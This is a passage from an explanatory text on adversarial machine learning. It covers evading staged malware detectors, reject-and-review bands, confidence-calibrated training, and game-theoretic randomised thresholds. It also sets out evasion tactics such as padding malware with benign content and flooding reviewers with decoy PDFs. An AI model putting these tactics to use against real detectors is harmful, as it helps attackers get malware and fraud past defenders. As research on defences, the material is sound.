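The first stage compares a program with known signatures. The second is a model that scores the program from its contents without running it. The third runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour, which takes much longer. In the standard system, every program that the second stage does not flag goes to the emulator. The other 36 systems save time with an additional, lower cut-off, ranging from 0.0001 to about 0.037. If the second stage's score is at or below this cut-off, the program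 passes as benign without further analysis.

Ponte and colleagues disguised 700 malicious programs by adding content from benign software or extra bytes at the end. They modelled four attackers. The least informed knew nothing about the system and used a surrogate, while the best informed had copies of the signatures and the second-stage model. None knew the actual thresholds, so the attackers with the real second-stage model had to set their own at the score that gave an FPR of 1% on other data. A program counted as evading a system if any disguise available to that attacker worked.

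Attackers who knew more about the full system produced disguises that evaded it more often. In the standard system, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid them. Changing the score threshold in the second stage would not have prevented that drop.

The systems also differed in security, even though their FPRs were nearly the same. One system with the highest cut-off was the fastest to train and caught about 96% of ordinary malware, close to the best result. But the systems trained that way were the least secure under attack. The standard system was the most secure against almost every attacker, though it took at least four seconds per program on average.

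Among the systems with the extra cut-off, the most secure used values in the middle of the range, about 0.003 to 0.005, rather than the strictest ones. A high cut-off makes evasion easier, because a disguised program that fools the second stage never reaches the emulator. A very low cut-off sends more programs to the emulator stage, which is less accurate on its own. The benefit of a stricter cut-off therefore depended on how well the emulator stage could judge the programs it received.

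Ponte and colleagues did not repeat the attacks at other FPRs, so their results do not show how much a system would gain from a stricter final threshold. They also attacked only the first two stages, then tested the resulting samples on the whole system. An attacker who could optimise against all three stages would do at least as well, though each query would have to wait for the emulator.

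## Does rejecting or reviewing uncertain cases stop evasion?

In the faster systems that Ponte and colleagues built, a program went to the slow emulator only if its score fell between two cut-offs. That range is a review band. A detector with a review band has two thresholds, t_low and t_high, and follows this rule:

block x if s(x) ≥ t_high

review x if t_low ≤ s(x) < t_high

pass x if s(x) < t_low.

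The review may be a person's judgement or a slower test such as a sandbox run. Some systems instead reject the input, meaning they refuse to classify it. Classifiers with many classes usually reject an input when their confidence, the probability they give to the most likely class, is below a threshold. With two classes, rejecting everything below 90% confidence is the same as having a review band from 0.1 to 0.9 on the probability that the input is malicious.

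In the linear example, suppose t_high stays at 10 and t_low is 8. DeepFool's input scores 9.88, so it goes to review, as does the input from almost any other attack designed to stop just below 10. A margin-maximising attack with a budget of 2 lowers the score to 6, which is below the review band, so its input avoids review. If an attacker rebuilds a boundary-crossing attack to target t_low, the band has the same effect as a stricter threshold.

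### How wide does the band have to be?

The next table uses the earlier model with normally distributed scores, in which benign scores average 0, malicious scores average 4 and the attacker can lower any score by 2. It assumes that t_high is 2.33 and that reviewers never make mistakes. The last two columns show how many malicious inputs out of a thousand pass.

| Review band | Benign inputs to review, per million | Boundary-crossing attacks built for 2.33 | Rebuilt or margin-maximising attacks |
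|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 629 | 629 |
| 2.00 to 2.33 | 12,850 | 23 | 500 |
| 1.33 to 2.33 | 81,900 | 4 | 251 |
| 0.33 to 2.33 | 361,000 | fewer than 1 | 47 |

The band misses exactly as many attacks as a single threshold at t_low would, but the defender reviews the benign inputs in the band instead of blocking them. To stop a margin-maximising attack, the defender must still lower t_low by the full amount that the attack lowers the score.

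*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar result in terms of distance. Suppose a two-class classifier labels every original input correctly, and every input lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary. An attacker with budget ε can move an input at most 0.25ε past the boundary, so a classifier that rejects everything within 0.25ε of the boundary will never accept an altered input with the wrong label. It will also classify inputs correctly after changes of up to half the budget. If some inputs start closer to the boundary, the attacker can move them past the rejection region, and the classifier will accept them with the wrong label.

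### Attacks that look for confident mistakes

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot argued in 2018 that attacks designed for ordinary classifiers make classifiers that can abstain look safer than they are. An ordinary attack succeeds once the label is wrong, so it may stop when the classifier is only 55% confident in that label. A system that rejects anything below 60% confidence would then reject the input, even if a longer search could have reached 95%.

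MaxConfidence attacks look for the input that the classifier gets wrong with the highest confidence. The attacker can run a search towards each wrong class and keep the most confident result. According to the *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers against attacks, this achieves the highest possible failure rate at every confidence threshold above 0.5, provided that the underlying search is perfect.

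Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, notes that someone attacking a single input doesn't need to know the threshold if it is at least one half. A wrong class with a probability above one half must be the likeliest class, so raising its probability is all the attacker has to do. Below one half this can go wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and the attacker has found two candidate inputs:

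| | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | accepted, correct |
| Second candidate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | accepted, wrong |

An attacker who only maximises the probability of a wrong class would pick the first candidate, which fails. Knowing the threshold also helps an attacker who has many inputs and limited computing time, because they can stop working on inputs that already exceed it.

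Goodfellow and two co-authors also proposed a curve for comparing classifiers that can abstain. It plots the success rate, the share of clean inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, against the failure rate, the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and labels wrongly. Like an ROC curve, it has one point for each threshold and shows how many clean inputs the defender gives up for each reduction in failures.

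The measured failure rate is reliable only if the attack is strong. Goodfellow therefore recommends "attack bundling", which runs several attacks on every input and keeps the most successful result for each. If one attack fools a classifier on half the inputs and another fools it on the other half, reporting either attack alone gives an error rate of 50%, but the bundle gives the true rate of 100%.

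### A classifier trained to doubt altered inputs

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with high confidence anywhere within the training budget ε. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this confidence doesn't extend sensibly to larger changes, and that attackers can often find confident mistakes just outside the budget. Their method, CCAT, instead trains the network to become less confident as an input moves away from the original. Half of each training batch is unaltered. For the other half, CCAT does the following:

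1. Search within ε for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
2. Compute the weight λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel and ρ is 10.
3. Train the network to output a mixture, with weight λ on the correct label and weight 1 − λ spread evenly over all the classes.

With ten classes, the probability that the network should give the correct class falls quickly:

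| Size of change, as a share of ε | λ | Target probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would also be unsure about images with changes larger than ε or of kinds it had never seen. If it is, the system can reject attacked images because the network's confidence is low.

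"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training: Generalizing to Unseen Attacks" sets the confidence threshold for its method, CCAT, using only clean images, so that the classifier accepts 99% of those it labels correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold was about 0.6. A defender can choose a threshold this way without knowing the attack, and knows roughly how many correctly labeled clean images the classifier will reject. Letting it reject 2% or 5% of them instead of 1% improved the results only slightly.

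To measure robustness, they used a confidence-thresholded robust error:

(images for which some permitted change produces an accepted, wrongly labelled input) / (images for which some permitted change produces an accepted input).

Leaving an image unchanged is also permitted, so the numerator includes mistakes on clean images. The denominator includes nearly every image, since the classifier accepts nearly every clean one. Rejecting an attacked image does not count against the defender under this measure.

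Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks, most of them adapted to maximise confidence, with up to 50 random restarts. For each image, they kept the most confident mistake that any attack had found. On SVHN, combining the attacks in this way raised the error for CCAT from 23.6% with the best single run to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, it raised the error from 52.1% to 56.0%.

The table gives the robust error in percent for ordinary adversarial training (AT) and CCAT. Both could reject images, and half of the training images for each were clean and half attacked. The training attacks were all ℓ∞ attacks with the smaller budget.

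| Attack | Digits, AT | Digits, CCAT | House numbers, AT | House numbers, CCAT | Photographs, AT | Photographs, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, larger budget | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
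| ℓ0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

CCAT did much better against unfamiliar kinds of attack and was more accurate on clean photographs. Against the attack it was trained against, it did better on only one of the three datasets. Even with the option to reject, it accepted and mislabelled more than two thirds of the photographs under that attack.

### Stronger attacks on CCAT

Chen and colleagues later attacked CCAT by combining AutoAttack with a search for the most confident mistake in each wrong class, much as MaxConfidence does. On images of house numbers, at almost the same budget as before, the error was 54.7% for CCAT and 53.9% for ordinary adversarial training with rejection, so CCAT's advantage disappeared.

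The two studies are not fully comparable. Chen and colleagues counted rejected clean images as errors, but also set the threshold to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. The extra clean rejections can explain only a small part of the rise from 39.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's worse results to the stronger attacks they used.

CCAT kept some of its advantage on digits. With the larger ℓ∞ budget, its error was 24.5%, while ordinary adversarial training failed on every image. But on house numbers and photographs, attacks with the larger budget succeeded against CCAT more than 90% of the time. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, also from 2023, describes CCAT as reliably rejecting altered inputs, which overstates its reliability given these results.

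*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) identifies a possible weakness in CCAT. Training controls the probability of the correct class, but at test time the system uses the probability of the most likely class. When the network is wrong, these are different classes, so the probability of the most likely class may be high even if training has lowered that of the correct class. The paper proposes training an additional output to adjust the confidence towards the probability of the correct class.

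Chen and colleagues' own defence, CPR, rejects an input if a short search finds a nearby point with a different label. Like region classification, it tends to catch inputs that have only just crossed the boundary, so the attacker needs an input whose nearby points also get the wrong label. With an adversarially trained network, CPR had an error of 43.3% on photographs at the standard budget, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold on the same kind of network. When the budget doubled, the errors rose to 82.9% and 89.5%. CPR therefore improves on the confidence threshold, but it doesn't stop most attacks on photographs at the larger budget, and it adds 10 to 20 gradient steps to every classification.

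### Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, tried to use this observation to protect iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. A fixed neural network turns each camera image into 4,096 features, and a simpler classifier uses them to assign the object to a class. Only the simpler classifier takes little enough computation to retrain on the robot.

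One defence for a robot's image classifier uses a support vector machine whose class scores fall as an input moves away from the training examples. Normally the robot picks the class with the highest score. With the defence, it picks that class only if the score is positive, and otherwise treats the image as adversarial or as an unfamiliar object.

Melis and colleagues attacked the system by maximising the margin within a fixed limit on how much the input could change. The rejection defence forced the attacker to make significantly larger changes for the same chance of success. It worked against images whose features landed in "blind spots", regions with few training examples. Biggio and Roli point out that when larger changes were allowed, the attack produced features that looked just like those of the wrong class, even though the image still did not resemble that object. Moving the rejection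 threshold can't separate two inputs with the same features, so the defender would have to retrain the network that produces them. A stricter threshold can catch more of the remaining blind-spot attacks, but it also makes the robot reject more ordinary images.

Stutz and colleagues found a similar contrast in two detectors that examine a network's internal features. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from those typical of each class, while LID uses a statistic based on the input's nearest neighbours. When the attacker started from random noise and searched nearby for inputs that produced a confident prediction, the Mahalanobis detector accepted none of them on SVHN and LID accepted 8.6%. But when the attacker started from real images of house numbers, the robust error was 73.0% for the Mahalanobis detector and 91.0% for LID.

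One of those attacks lowered the probability of the correct class, the other raised that of a wrong class, and Stutz and colleagues kept whichever mistake had the higher confidence. Neither attack targeted the detectors. A detector that works against attacks of one typical confidence may therefore fail when the attacker aims for higher confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

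### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

It seems that it should be easier to notice something wrong with an input than to work out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector labels an original input x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε of it. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every version within ε/2. Given an altered input x′, the classifier works as follows:

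1. Run the detector on x′, and use its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of x′ for any input that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an input, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

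Tramèr used this to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector for photographs had a claimed accuracy of 75% under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. For the Mahalanobis detector, also among the 12, the published results implied at least 81% accuracy on photographs under ℓ∞ changes of up to 20/255, but Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 94.1% with less than half that budget.

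Most of the 14 evaluations used fixed attacks rather than attacks adapted to the detector. The proof shows that anyone who believes these claims should also believe there has been a breakthrough in classification, though Tramèr notes that it does not show the claims to be false.

One limit of the theorem is that step 2 may take an impractical amount of computation, so a good detector may not give us a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that this shouldn't make the claims much more believable, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power.

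Rejection still offers an advantage, since the detector is robust to twice the perturbation budget. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point the classifier labels differently. Published guarantees fit this well. One classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255.

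Tramèr's construction rejects every clean input for which the original classifier was not robust. CPR is a practical version of it. To avoid rejecting too many clean photographs, Chen and colleagues had to use a search radius of 0.0055, about a third of Tramèr's ε/2.

The proof also requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. If the attacker can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them, the keyword budget does not meet this requirement, because the attacker cannot turn the altered file back into the original. Tramèr's result is therefore a useful warning about malware detectors, but does not strictly apply to them.

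### What does review cost?

Suppose a review costs c_R and always gives the right answer, and let q be the probability that an input with a given score is malicious. Passing the input costs q · c_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)c_FP. Review is the cheapest option when

c_R/c_FN < q < 1 − c_R/c_FP.

In the model, with a thousand benign inputs for every malicious one and misses 267 times as bad as false alarms, the best single threshold under attack gave a total loss of about 146,000. If a review adds a tenth as much loss as a false alarm, the best review band reduces the total to about 49,000. This band runs from 0.51 to 5.55, so the defender reviews nearly everything suspicious and blocks almost nothing automatically. If a review adds half as much loss as a false alarm, the total is about 113,000.

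These savings depend on having enough reviewers. The cheaper case requires about 306,000 reviews per million benign inputs, or 5,100 hours at one minute each. Many defenders could staff only a narrow review band, which mainly catches attacks that nobody has adapted to evade it.

Reviewers also make mistakes. People can easily recognise what a photograph shows when its pixels are only slightly altered, but they can't tell whether a PDF is malicious by looking at it. A sandbox is better suited to checking PDFs, but it takes 45 seconds per file. At that rate, one machine would need about 160 days to check 306,000 files. When the band runs from 0.33 to 2.33, reviewers see around 620 benign inputs for every malicious one, so they may well become careless.

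Sometimes nobody is available to review the input in time. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign and then needs a human to adjust its speed. They object to measures that never count rejecting an altered input as an error, and propose counting it as one if the change to the input was small. The table gives the resulting error rate, in percent, for attacks within the standard budget.

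| Defence | Digits, only clean rejections count | Digits, changes up to 5% of budget count | Digits, up to 10% count | Photographs, only clean rejections count | Photographs, up to 5% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 92.6 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| CPR with adversarial training | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

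CCAT does so badly because its training makes confidence fall steeply as an image is changed. With a training budget of 0.3, the target confidence after a change of 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.55. Chen and colleagues could make CCAT reject 99.3% of the test digits by changing each pixel by at most that amount. The steep fall helps CCAT reject unfamiliar attacks, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to force a rejection.

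### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker may want to overwhelm the reviewers by forcing rejections, which can be much easier than evasion. To fill the queue of a malware filter, the attacker can send harmless PDFs with suspicious features, such as JavaScript that runs on opening but does nothing. The files don't have to work as malware or stay close to any original, so the resistance to small changes shown in the table above would not prevent this.

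Suppose the band runs from 2.00 to 2.33 and reviewers can handle 13,500 inputs. In the model, the band normally contains 12,850 benign inputs, and a boundary-crossing attack built for 2.33 adds 606 malicious ones. If the attacker also adds 13,500 harmless decoys that score in the band, the reviewers can check only half the queue. If the system passes the rest, about 303 malicious inputs get through. If it blocks the rest, it blocks about 6,400 benign inputs from ordinary users and half of the decoys.

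The defender may respond by raising t_low to shorten the review queue. Raising it to 2.33 removes the band, so inputs altered to score just below 2.33 evade detection again. An attacker who can provoke this change doesn't have to lower the score as much as one who must get below the whole band.

Limiting how many reviews each sender can trigger makes flooding harder, but an attacker with many accounts can spread files among them. Grouping near-identical files also saves work, but if reviewers clear a whole group after checking one harmless member, the attacker can hide malware among the decoys.

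## How should a threshold be set when the attacker reacts to it?

Suppose a server flags any address that makes 20 or more login attempts a minute. An attacker guessing passwords who knows this rule will make 19. Lowering the threshold to 5 limits the attacker to 4 guesses a minute, but also flags many users who have forgotten their passwords.

Here the score measures both how suspicious the attacker looks and how much the attacker gets done. Staying far below the threshold means making fewer guesses, so the attacker gets as close to it as possible. The expected-cost formula finds the best threshold for a fixed set of attacks, but here the attacker changes the attacks whenever the threshold changes.

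Keeping the threshold secret may not help for long. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the classifier's decisions can efficiently learn a close copy.

### The operating-point game

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, treat the problem as a game in which both sides choose a threshold. The defender chooses t. The attacker chooses a level a, and sends the most intense attack that a detector with its threshold at a would miss. The attack gets through if a ≤ t. The payoffs are:

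attacker's gain = r(a) if a ≤ t, and −P if a > t

defender's cost = B(t) + L(a) if a ≤ t, and B(t) if a > t.

The reward r(a) and the harm L(a) both grow with the intensity a of the attack. P is the attacker's penalty for getting caught, such as having the server block their address. B(t) is the background loss at threshold t from false alarms and from attacks by people who do not react to the threshold. The attacker can also choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero.

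There are two standard ways to solve such a game. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at the same time, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker learns it before responding. If the strategy is random, the attacker knows the probability of each threshold but not which one the defender will draw. Lisý and colleagues think the Stackelberg model fits better when the detector is public, because the attacker can then test attacks on a private copy.

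### An example with two thresholds

The numbers below are invented. The background loss is 6 under the strict threshold and 2 under the lenient one. An undetected attack does 3 units of harm at 4 guesses a minute and 10 units at 19, and the attacker gains the same amounts. The penalty is 2.

| | Attacker makes 4 guesses | Attacker makes 19 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (t = 5) | defender's cost 9, attacker's gain 3 | defender's cost 6, attacker's gain −2 |
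| Lenient threshold (t = 20) | defender's cost 5, attacker's gain 3 | defender's cost 12, attacker's gain 10 |

If the defender always uses the lenient threshold, the attacker makes 19 guesses and the defender's loss is 12. If the defender always uses the strict one, the attacker makes 4 guesses and the loss is 9, so strict is the better fixed choice.

If the defender announces that each day's threshold will be strict with probability 60%, an attacker who makes 19 guesses can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, less than the certain 3 from making 4 guesses. The attacker therefore makes 4, and the defender's average cost is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. That is 18% less than with the best fixed threshold, because the risk of a strict day keeps the attacker to 4 guesses on lenient days too. Any probability above 7/12, or about 58%, has this effect, and the cost approaches 7.33 as the probability falls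 toward 7/12.

Without a commitment, the defender does slightly worse. If the attacker were sure to make only 4 guesses, the defender would be tempted to use the lenient threshold every day, and the attacker would then go back to 19. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender still uses the strict threshold 7/12 of the time, but the attacker makes 19 guesses 40% of the time, and the defender's loss is 7.8. The defender therefore does better by publishing the probabilities, as long as each draw stays secret and the attacker believes the announcement.

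### Results on real ROC curves

Lisý and colleagues applied the game to ROC curves from a real network intrusion detection system, which looked for behaviour such as password cracking. They assumed that half of the attackers react. They set the cost of false positives at 15 and the penalty at 2, and let the attacker's reward rise with intensity to about 10. In the two games they describe most fully, the defender chose among 11 thresholds.

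In the equilibrium with commitment, the defender used the threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time and used stricter ones often enough to restrain the attacker. The attacker used less than half the intensity that the best fixed threshold would have allowed. The defender's cost fell by more than 10%.

On 34 further curves, randomising cut the defender's cost by 5% to 20% (15% on average) with commitment and by 0.5% to 14% (9% on average) without it, compared with the best fixed threshold for a reacting attacker. In the two detailed games, that fixed threshold was only a little better than one that ignored the attacker's reaction, so most of the benefit came from randomising.

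This required the defender to use some very strict thresholds. One, used in 13.5% of draws, had an FPR of just under 80% and alone added almost 11 percentage points to the average FPR. A malware detector that has to keep its FPR below 0.1% could use such a threshold at most about once in 800 draws. In the password example, a strict draw that rare would restrain the attacker only if the penalty were nearly 5,600 instead of 2. The method therefore suits cases where a false alarm does little harm, or where the attacker loses a great deal by getting caught.

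Lisý and colleagues also varied the penalty in games with only two thresholds. With a higher penalty, the defender could use the second threshold less often and still have a lower total cost. Once the penalty reached 5, frequent use of the strictest threshold made the attacker give up. Two thresholds were enough to reduce the defender's cost substantially. Some games have no exact solution with any finite number of thresholds, but they proved that a modest grid of thresholds comes close. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the background cost is a convex curve, 120 thresholds guarantee a result within 0.05 of the best possible.

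Their analysis also undermines a common way of repairing an ROC curve, which assumes that attacks stay the same when the threshold changes. Suppose one threshold catches 60% of attacks at an FPR of 2%, another catches 90% at 10%, and one between them catches only 70% at 6%. Textbooks recommend choosing between the outer two with a coin toss, because this catches 75% on average at the same 6% FPR. But an attacker who reacts to the middle threshold will aim just below it, while one who faces the coin toss will aim just below one of the outer two. The two policies may therefore lead to quite different amounts of harm.

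### Capping what the attacker can gain

Lisý and colleagues take the detector's score as given. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any classifier and still find that the defender must randomise. The defender needs to mix only classifiers that set a threshold on the attacker's reward. In their equilibrium, the attacker concentrates on the most rewarding attacks, choosing each roughly in proportion to how often normal users behave the same way. These attacks are therefore hard to flag without also flagging ordinary users.

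Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extended the model to several types of attacker and more realistic payoffs. With one type, the solution has a simple form. The defender chooses a cap, G, on the attacker's expected gain. If an attack would earn g undetected and lose ℓ when caught, the defender flags it with probability

max(0, (g − G)/(g + ℓ)).

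This is the smallest probability that keeps the expected gain at or below G. In the password example, setting G = 3 means flagging 19 guesses with probability (10 − 3)/(10 + 2) = 7/12, as found above, and never flagging 4 guesses.

To illustrate the method, Roussillon and Loiseau used 284,807 card payments from September 2013, 0.17% of them fraudulent. They assumed that a thief gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise, so the formula becomes 1 − G/amount. When they set the cost of blocking an honest payment at 0.6% of its value, the bank flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a cap G of about €70. At a cost of 7.4%, the bank flagged the same payment only about 10% of the time, which corresponds to a cap of about €630. The example uses only the payment's amount, but a real bank would also consider what else it knows about the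 customer.

In this model, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender also loses from false alarms, but the attacker cannot affect those, so committing to a threshold first gives the defender no advantage over moving at the same time as the attacker. The gap between 15% and 9% in the intrusion-detection results arises because the penalty there hurts the attacker without directly benefiting the defender.

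### A theorem that seems to disagree

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) that for any randomised binary classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. They measure performance by adversarial risk, the expected share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker can change each one by up to ε. The attacker knows the classifier's probabilities but not the results of its random draws.

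The argument goes as follows:

1. For each input, take the probability that the randomised classifier flags it.
2. Choose a level α between 0 and 1, and build a deterministic classifier that flags an input whenever this probability is above α.
3. The adversarial risk of the randomised classifier is at least the average risk of these deterministic classifiers over all values of α.
4. At least one of them must be no worse than the average, and the defender can use that one.

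A deterministic classifier that replaces a mixture may be more complicated than any classifier in the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which no single linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two of them by coin toss gives a risk of 1/4. The coin toss helps because, on some inputs, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. A deterministic classifier could do at least as well here by flagging an input only when both linear classifiers would flag it. Its boundary wouldn't be a straight line, though, so a defender who can use only linear classifiers would still benefit from the coin toss.

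Even this benefit disappears when the thresholds all apply to a single score. An input that passes a strict threshold also passes every more lenient one, so an attacker who lowers the score as far as possible fools every threshold they could have fooled separately. The risk of a random threshold is therefore the average of the risks of the fixed ones, and the best fixed threshold does at least as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues make the same point about classifiers with parallel boundaries.

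The theorem and the game are consistent because their attackers have different goals. In adversarial risk, every successful attack counts the same, and the attacker loses nothing by lowering the score further or getting caught, so the attacker maximises the margin whatever the threshold. In the operating-point game, lowering the score makes an attack less rewarding, so uncertainty about the threshold reduces what the attacker can expect to gain. If 4 guesses were worth as much to the password attacker as 19 and did no more than 3 units of harm, the attacker would always make 4, and the defender would do best to use the lenient threshold every day.

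This also helps explain an earlier result that seems to be the opposite. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. As Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out, the proof uses a "regularized" attacker, whose objective includes a penalty for attacking. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, Pinot and colleagues' randomised defence was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The 2023 theorem does not cover this experiment, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the theorem does not hold for more than two.

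Vorobeychik and Li also found that the value of randomising depends on the attacker. They considered a defender with two classifiers of different accuracy. If the attacker crafts an input to evade one of them, the defender should pick either one with equal probability, even though one is more accurate. If the attack affects inputs indiscriminately, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier. Randomising helps little against crafted inputs when the classifiers are alike. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time in this model.

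### Attackers who try again

A random threshold gives the attacker a reason to resubmit an attack that failed. Suppose the server in the password example draws a new threshold for every attempt instead of every day. The strong attack has a 40% chance of passing on each attempt, so an attacker who tries it five times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

An attacker can exploit a random defence by submitting the same input repeatedly until it is misclassified. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who ask for something until their parents give in. If the defence classifies an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. At 99% per attempt, it has a 37% chance of classifying all 100 attempts correctly. A deterministic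 defence gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting an input doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues compared two versions of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version drew new random noise each time an image was submitted, and the other reused the same noise for every image. Against an attacker who just resubmitted the image, the version with new noise was less robust at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that its designers used.

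They also argue that randomness adds little against stronger attacks with full knowledge of the model. This held for randomised smoothing, but less clearly for a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise). That defence's accuracy under attack was 67% with fixed noise and 88% with the original random noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the original, so unpredictability did seem to help, though a little was enough.

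Whether retries defeat random switching between thresholds depends on the penalty for detection. An attacker who makes up to 19 guesses, each with a 60% chance of facing the strict threshold, can expect 1.5 detections before the first success. The penalties total 3, which leaves a gain of 7, compared with 3 from the weak attack. To make the attacker prefer the weak attack again, the defender has to use the strict threshold at least 7/9 of the time. This raises the defender's loss from 7.33 to 8.11, still below the 9 of the best fixed threshold. If detection carries no penalty, the strong attack eventually succeeds unless the defender always uses the strict threshold.

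The defender can draw one random threshold each day and apply it to everyone, so that repeating the same attack on the same day gains nothing. But the attacker may then be able to probe for that day's threshold using cheap accounts. The defender can also remove the randomness by taking a majority vote over several fixed draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that with enough draws, this deterministic classifier performs nearly as well under attack as the random one. For thresholds on a single score, though, a majority vote is the same as using the median threshold, which is itself fixed, so an attacker can keep its score just below it.

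### When honest people react too

Honest people may also change their behaviour when a threshold decides who gets a loan or a university place. In the model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016), an institution publishes its rule, and applicants then change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change requires. The institution moves first, as in a Stackelberg game, so it should choose its rule with the applicants' response in mind.

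Suppose a lender rejects applicants with a risk score of 50 or more. A loan is worth €1,000 to each applicant, and applicants can pay €100 per point to lower their score without becoming any more likely to repay. Everyone who scores below 60 can afford to get under the threshold. The lender's best response is to lower the threshold to 40. Applicants who originally scored between 40 and 50 can still afford to get under it, but those who scored between 50 and 60 no longer can.

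The lender has lowered the threshold by the full amount that applicants can lower their scores, which is the rule t′ = t − A from the malware model. For malware, this adds false positives because benign files keep their original scores. Here, honest applicants lower their scores too, so the lender accepts the same people as before anyone reacted. But an applicant who scored 45, and would have been accepted under the old threshold without paying anything, now has to pay €500 to be accepted.

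*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) calls this cost the social burden and shows that it rises when an institution defends its accuracy against gaming. The burden can also be unequal. If lowering the score costs some applicants €200 a point, those who originally scored between 45 and 50 can't afford the change, and the lender rejects them even though they are as creditworthy as others it accepts.

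The same thing can happen with filters for spam and malware. For example, a newsletter publisher may reword honest emails to get past a strict spam filter. The filter's measured false positive rate will then look better than it should, because it doesn't count the time the publisher spent rewording.

### Which attacker should the defender plan for?

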